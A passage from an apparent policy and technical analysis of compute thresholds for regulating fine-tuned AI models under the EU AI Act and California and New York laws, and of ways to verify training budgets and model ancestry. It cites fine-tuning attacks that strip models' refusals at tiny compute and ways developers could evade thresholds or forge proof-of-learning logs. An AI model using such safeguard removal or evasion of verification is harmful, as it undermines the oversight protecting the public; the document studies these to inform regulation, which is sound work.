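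A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach as companies use more compute. It would also have covered modifications that used little compute compared with the original training of a very large model. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the draft's threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was only 1.5% of the original compute.

But the draft also covered a case that the final rule for modifiers leaves out. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. Under the draft, that company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. Under the final criterion, it has added only 22% of the original compute and isn't a provider at all, unless the Commission decides the change was significant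 anyway. If it isn't a provider, there may be no assessment of the finished model's systemic risk.

The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the one-third rule since. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Raising the 10²⁵ threshold would also raise the substitute threshold for modifying models with systemic risk. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not change the schedule for the duties on general-purpose models.

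The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and missing summaries of training data. As described there, neither set concerns modified models, so the one-third rule still seems untested.

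### The scale of the rule: Deep Ignorance

Even the 10,000-step attack on the Deep Ignorance models used only a tiny share of the original compute:

| | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 100% |
| One-third threshold | 183 billion | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 33.3% |
| Attack | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.055% |

The threshold is about 600 times the attack. At the same batch size, reaching it would take roughly six million steps instead of 10,000.

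The example illustrates only scale, because the models took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, which puts them below the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model. They would have exceeded the consultation draft's criterion of 10²² FLOP, but the draft's fixed threshold for modifiers would still have been about 260 times the compute used in the attack.

The gap can be far wider for a model that does exceed the current criterion. A third of Qwen3-8B's training data is 12 trillion tokens, so the threshold is 15 million times the 800,000 tokens used in the 100-step run from the earlier comparison with jailbreak prompts. Runs of about that size can remove a model's refusals.

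### American laws

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a fixed threshold for fine-tuning, but it never became law. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model with its own responsible developer. Otherwise, the result would have been a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to account for the risks of such changes in its safety plan.

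With the hardware figures from the EU example and a price of $3 per processor-hour, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $50 million. The cost condition would therefore have made a difference only if the price of compute fell to about a fifth of that level.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models and argued that smaller, specialised ones could prove just as dangerous.

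SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the total includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, the model becomes a frontier model.

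The result is different when another company does the additional training. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that this person has used or intends to use, so a company seems to become one only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The three rules can therefore disagree about the same fine-tuning run:

| Fine-tuning by another company | EU criterion | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
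|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ on a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ (20%) | not a provider | developer of a new covered model | probably not a frontier developer |
| 10²⁵ on a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ (50%) | provider | not covered | not a frontier developer |

(For SB 1047, the table assumes that the run also met the cost conditions.)

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define how large a modification has to be to count as substantial.

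New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As first passed in 2025, it combined thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in cost, and it separately covered some models made by distillation. The legislature later amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, including the 10²⁶ threshold. Neither law has a fine-tuning threshold like the one in SB 1047.

### Arguments for counting compute

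Companies plan and pay for compute in advance, so they usually know before a large training run whether it will cross a threshold. They can then prepare the documentation while they train, or choose a smaller run. They couldn't be as sure beforehand if the threshold depended on a test of the finished model.

Compute also takes fairly little effort to estimate. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it easy to check whether the general-purpose criterion covers their models. The one-third rule is somewhat harder to apply because it requires a figure from another company, but the calculation takes minutes.

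Small companies will rarely meet the criterion. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which compares ways to decide which modifiers to regulate, lists this as an advantage because the modifiers who use the most compute tend to have the most resources. The Commission expects that few modifications currently cross its threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and regulators can measure it early. They consider it too imprecise to determine by itself which safety measures a developer should take, and argue that those decisions should depend on evaluations of the models the filter selects.

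This argument is stronger for original training than for modifications. Models trained from scratch with a thousand times more compute are generally much more capable. There is no comparable evidence that modifications using 40% of the original compute are riskier than those using 0.1%, and the ease of removing refusals suggests that the relation between compute and risk is weak. Compute is a better guide to how much new data a modifier used than to risk, and the amount of new data is one of the Commission's reasons for the threshold. The one-third rule therefore fits the duties on copyright and data summaries better than those on systemic risk.

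### Arguments against it

The main objection is that dangerous modifications can take very little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* gives the removal of safeguards as an example. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover an enormous number of harmless modifications. A threshold of 0.05% would have covered the Deep Ignorance attack, but it would still be more than 20,000 times the compute used in the 100-step run on Qwen3-8B.

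Companies can also stop just below a threshold. Under the criterion, a modifier who uses 33% of the original compute has no duties and one who uses 34% has some, although the two models may behave almost identically. Any sharp threshold has this problem, including one on weight distance.

Splitting the work among several companies creates a larger gap. Suppose that each company in a chain adds just under a third of the compute used so far and passes the model on. Every step multiplies the total by almost 4/3, so after three companies it is

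$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^3 \approx 2.4$$

times the original. Together they have added about 140% of the original compute, and none of them has crossed the threshold. If regulators measured every step against the first model instead, three companies could still add almost 100%. The Commission could treat companies that act on each other's behalf as one, but an open-weight model can pass through several unrelated hands without any plan.

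Better techniques can weaken a threshold over time. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine ways to make models more capable with less training compute, such as fine-tuning, reusing or expanding existing models, and letting a model do more computation when it answers. They worry that developers could use these techniques to stay below legal thresholds while their models remain just as dangerous. Their paper is about thresholds for whole models, but the same problem affects the one-third rule. If a better method halves the compute needed for a given improvement, a modification that used to take 40% of the original model's training compute takes only 20% and falls below the threshold.

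The choice of method can also matter under rules that don't count compute. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it to argue that it hasn't substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same.

### Could the law measure behaviour instead?

The European Commission has considered a test based on behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They suggest comparing what the original and modified models can do, or comparing their answers to individual questions. They also discuss using proxies instead, such as the compute and data that went into the modification. The study doesn't represent the Commission's official position, but the Commission (2025) later wrote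 that the collection of studies containing this one had informed its guidelines.

The guidelines nevertheless use a proxy. In its consultation draft, the AI Office called benchmarks too immature to decide reliably whether a model is general-purpose, and it wanted a criterion that many companies could easily check. The Commission has left open using benchmarks for that decision later. Neither the draft nor the guidelines propose a threshold on weight distance.

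Rounding a model to 4 bits can move its weights about as far as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. Many people who only compress models would therefore count as providers under a weight-distance threshold low enough to cover that fine-tuning.

For high-risk AI systems, such as systems that help select job applicants, EU law already uses a test based on a change's effects. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" creates a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Substantial modifications include changes to the system's intended purpose and unplanned changes that affect its compliance with the law. The test has no numerical threshold, so authorities have to judge each case.

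*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) illustrates the kind of evidence that could support such a judgment. In its example report, fine-tuning reduced how often a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The report presents this drop as relevant evidence but does not draw a legal conclusion. Even a precise compute figure would not have revealed the change.

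But a behavioural test can detect changes only in the behaviour it covers. A regulator who tested only general knowledge and reasoning would have seen little change in the tampered models that Hossain and colleagues selected, even though they had become much more willing to help with harmful requests. To catch such modifications, the law would also have to require tests of refusals, and someone would have to decide how large a drop in refusals is significant.

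## Can an outsider check either number?

Anyone who has both sets of weights can calculate the distance between them in minutes. A fine-tuning budget is much harder to check, because a finished model contains no record of the steps that produced it. Researchers have designed methods for trainers to prove what they did. A regulator with a compute threshold needs to know both that a trainer did the declared work and that it did nothing else, but most of these methods are better at showing the first.

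### What each measure requires

To calculate the L2 distance, an outsider needs the modified weights and the original weights they were trained from, and the two models must have the same architecture. The right original is easy to get for an open-weight model. For Qwen3-8B in bfloat16, each set of weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. The calculation takes about three operations per weight, or 24 billion, so a computer spends most of the time reading the files. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's online service, usually only the provider can calculate the distance.

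A budget has to come from whoever did the training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists the records that a developer can sign and attach to a particular model file, including the data, the code, the optimizer, the learning rate schedule, the batch size, the type of processor, and the start and end times. These records cover most of what a complete budget statement needs. But a signature only establishes who made a claim and which file it refers to, so the claim could still be false.

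### What the weights alone can show

Weights do carry evidence of ancestry. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models could have started from separate random weights. (This is a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied reinforcement learning.)

The test relies on the fact that hidden units have no natural order. If two models started from separate random weights, the tenth unit in a layer of one has no particular reason to resemble the tenth unit in the other. Fine-tuning leaves units in place, so related models resemble each other position by position. For each layer, the test pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs that make the total cosine similarity of their incoming weights as high as possible. It then calculates a rank correlation between the positions:

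$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here $h$ is the number of units and $\pi(i)$ is the position of the unit paired with unit $i$. If four units each pair with the unit in the same position, $r$ is 1. If they pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences in position add up to 10 and $r$ is 1 − 60/60 = 0. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a weak correlation is unlikely to arise by chance. The test combines the results from all the layers into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this well.

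The researchers applied the test to the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture, and it identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which developers produced from Llama 2 in two rounds of fine-tuning. According to the paper, this took 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's training budget. Even a modification above the EU's one-third criterion can therefore leave a model's ancestry easy to detect.

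The rate of false alarms is known in advance. An auditor who calls two models related whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will be wrong about 5% of unrelated pairs. This holds for any training data, provided that at least one model was trained by a method that treats all hidden units alike, such as Adam or plain gradient descent. As a check, the researchers trained two models, each with 7 billion weights, on the same data but starting from different random weights. The p-values at four points during training were between 0.64 and 0.82, so the shared training data didn't cause a false alarm.

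Anyone can defeat this test by reordering the hidden units. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore developed a second test for layers that multiply two sets of hidden values. Reordering the units in such a layer without changing its output should require reordering both sets in the same way. The second test pairs one model's units with the other's, first using one set of values and then using the other, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still recognised a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 such layers with one trained from scratch.

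The second test has no exact guarantee against false alarms. Across 141 unrelated pairs, its p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. For the two models trained on the same data, one of the four p-values was 0.027, so a threshold of 0.05 would have produced a false alarm. Related pairs typically scored below 10⁻⁶⁰, so a much stricter threshold would still detect most of them.

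Weight distance can also serve as a test of ancestry, but it needs a baseline, because earlier work found that related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared each distance with the distances from 99 copies of the same model whose units they had randomly reordered. For related models, the real distance was smaller than all 99, which gives a p-value of 0.01. Comparing the models' outputs worked less well. The predictions of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did.

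HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares products of certain weight matrices that stay the same under simple changes that preserve a model's outputs. *ImF* (2025) explains that the method relies on the direction of a model's weights staying stable after the original training. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef identified the right base model in all 48 test cases across six model families. That result measures how well HuRef chooses among candidates, so it doesn't give the false alarm rate for models descended from none of them. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues describe changes to the weights that stop HuRef from recognizing a model's origin but don't stop their own second test.

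None of these tests measures how much training went into a change. A very small p-value can come from ten steps of fine-tuning or from 750 billion tokens. The tests by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues don't show which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. They also classify a distilled model as unrelated to its teacher if it started from its own random weights. An auditor could use them to show that a supposedly original model is a modified Llama 2, but would still need training records to tell whether the modification crossed the one-third threshold.

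### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check such records without repeating the whole run. They mainly wanted to help developers prove that they had trained a model that someone else claimed as their own. The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps. The trainer also logs which examples went into each batch, a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
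2. The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it, ideally with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, they must pass a statistical test. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.
4. The verifier selects some of the saved checkpoints and reruns the next $k$ steps from each, using the logged data and settings.
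5. The verifier compares the resulting weights $W'_{t+k}$ with the next checkpoint in the log, $W_{t+k}$, and accepts the segment if

$$\lVert W'_{t+k} - W_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta .$$

The method therefore uses a norm to check a budget. Suppose a log for the four-weight model from the first section records four steps from (4, 2, −2, 1) to (4.4, 2, −2, 1), and a verifier reruns them with the logged data and settings. If the rerun ends at (4.401, 2, −2, 1), its distance from the logged endpoint is 0.001, so a verifier using a tolerance of 0.01 accepts the log. If it ends at (4.2, 2, −2, 1), the distance is 0.2 and the verifier rejects the log.

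The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because a rerun rarely gives exactly the same weights. Processors round after each addition and don't always add numbers in the same order. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. These tiny differences grow as training continues.

Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier trained for 200 epochs, or 78,000 steps. When they repeated the run with the same starting weights, batches and settings, the two models ended up 95.5% as far apart as two independently trained ones. When they reran single steps, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the full-run error to 57% of that distance, but they made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage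 point. Verifiers therefore have to check short segments. Saving the weights about once per epoch, as many developers already do, kept the error well below the distance between independent models.

Fine-tuning probably needs a much smaller tolerance than training from random weights. Two fine-tuned copies of one model are usually far closer together than two independently trained models, so a tolerance that works for training from random weights could be larger than the entire change from fine-tuning.

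Fine-tuning also starts from existing weights, and Jia and colleagues would require a proof for those too. Uncertainty accumulates along such a chain, so if each honest proof passes 99% of the time, a chain of three passes 97% of the time. For a modified open-weight model, the verifier could instead compare the starting weights with the published file. But the EU criterion also depends on the compute used for the original training, which only the original developer could prove.

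### How the tolerance weakens the proof

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance, because a distance reduces billions of weights to one number. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that dishonest trainers can exploit the tolerance to forge a log that passes the check. These forgeries worked across different versions of the check and took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. The paper's eight authors include all seven people who proposed proof-of-learning.

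They argue that nobody knows how to set the tolerance well. The verifier will accept forged steps if the tolerance is too loose and reject honest ones if it is too tight. Finding the best compromise would require a precise model of how noise affects training. Checking only some of the steps is another weakness because a forger may be able to influence which ones the verifier picks. They conclude that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

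Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded by combining several checks. They rerun a segment of training and divide the error by the distance the weights moved during that segment, so less error is tolerated when the weights moved only a little. They also have the trainer commit to a random seed that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, which makes it harder to fabricate a training history afterwards.

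Another of their checks doesn't require rerunning any training. Models briefly do better on examples they have just seen than on similar unseen ones. The verifier measures how much the model's advantage on each example grew during a segment, both for examples the trainer says it used and for examples it didn't use. Suppose 4% of the declared examples show as little growth as the bottom 10% of the unused ones. If the trainer had skipped every declared example, this figure would be about 10%, so the trainer can have skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of them. This check takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

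Choi and colleagues report that their methods catch all known attacks on proof-of-learning and can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. They don't claim the methods are provably robust, and new attacks could still succeed.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) tried to remove the noise instead of tolerating it. Their trainer calculates with more precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results and shares some of the rounding decisions with the auditor. This reproduced training and fine-tuning exactly on three types of Nvidia processor. The auditor can then require identical weights, which leaves no tolerance to exploit. The larger of their two models, a version of GPT-2, had 117 million weights, about 1/70 as many as Qwen3-8B.

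### Showing that nothing is missing

A valid log shows that a trainer did the work it records, but it doesn't rule out unlogged work, such as failed runs or the training of another model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes closing this gap by monitoring the chips used for large training runs.

In his design, software built into each chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments and stores a hash of them. The chip's owner has to provide a training transcript for each saved copy, containing the data, settings and intermediate weights. The verifier checks the transcript much as in proof-of-learning, again accepting a rerun if its L2 distance from the logged weights is small. The check would run on computers both sides trust, so the owner wouldn't have to reveal the data or the model. A register of chip owners and random inspections would make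 it hard to hide chips.

Shavit also calculated how many inspections this would take. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and the part of a run beyond the permitted limit uses as much compute as the training of GPT-3, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Finishing that part in 30 days takes about 121 chips. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, 95% of the 121 will have done so at least once. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then $q$ = 0.00115. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the number of inspections $s$ must satisfy

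$$1 - (1-q)^s \ge 0.9,$$

which gives about 2,000 inspections a month, or 24,300 a year. Larger runs use more chips and are easier to catch. For 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU's substitute threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk, the same formula gives about 2,300 a year. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

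The system would miss most tampering. One of the Deep Ignorance attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. If each processor saved a copy every ten days, there would be only a 13% chance that at least one saved a copy during the attack, and an inspector would still have to choose the right processor. Shavit deliberately leaves out small-scale fine-tuning, much of which people can do on consumer hardware. Monitoring it would require surveillance of personal computers, which he considers unacceptable.

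A developer could split one long run into several short ones and report each as a separate model. Shavit suggests preventing this by requiring every run to start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. Fine-tuning can't meet that requirement because it starts from trained weights, so the verifier would have to trace each starting model back to a known original.

### What had been demonstrated by 2026

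*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both scaling proof-of-learning to large models and making it robust as unsolved. Several later projects build parts of a solution:

- *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working prototype of a platform that runs the training itself and signs a record of it, so a verifier doesn't have to rely on the developer's own account. It handles only classification and regression on tables and images.
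- In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a client commits to its checkpoints before anyone draws the segments to check. A committee then reruns those segments, and the company is paid only if they all pass.
- *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a chain of signed records. The verifier checks that every step starts from the weights and optimizer state where the previous one ended, and that the last record matches the finished model. Leaving out a stage in the middle would break the chain.

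Hardware that counts operations could catch training runs that a developer doesn't declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG, a proposed design in which a second processor sits next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. It would count FLOP and could help prove that certain operations did not happen. None of this work is an independent check of a large language model's full training compute, so regulators still rely heavily on what companies declare.

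### How each number can mislead

A company that hopes to stay below the one-third threshold, and so avoid a provider's duties, could understate its fine-tuning budget by omitting an earlier round of fine-tuning or the compute used to generate private training data. A developer who wants a safeguard to look strong might instead overstate the budget of the attack it survived. Proof-of-learning is better suited to detecting overstatement, since it can expose claimed training steps that never happened.

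It is hard to lie about a weight distance when both weight files are public, because anyone can repeat the calculation. But a developer could still make the distance misleading by reordering or rescaling the hidden units, as described earlier, or by measuring from a later checkpoint instead of the true original.

| Way to mislead | Effect on the reported number | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
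| Omit an earlier round of fine-tuning | budget too low | comparing the starting weights with the published original |
| Omit separate runs that count towards the total | budget too low | records from every chip |
| Claim steps that never happened | budget too high | rerunning randomly chosen segments |
| Reorder or rescale hidden units | distance too high | matching and rescaling the units before subtracting |
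| Measure from a later checkpoint | distance too low | repeating the calculation with the published original |
| Submit a different model from the one in use | either number wrong | comparing the hash of the submitted file with that of the file in use |

The last check is straightforward for a model that people can download. If a company offers a model only through an online service, outsiders can't see which file is running, and they need access to the company's servers to check either number.
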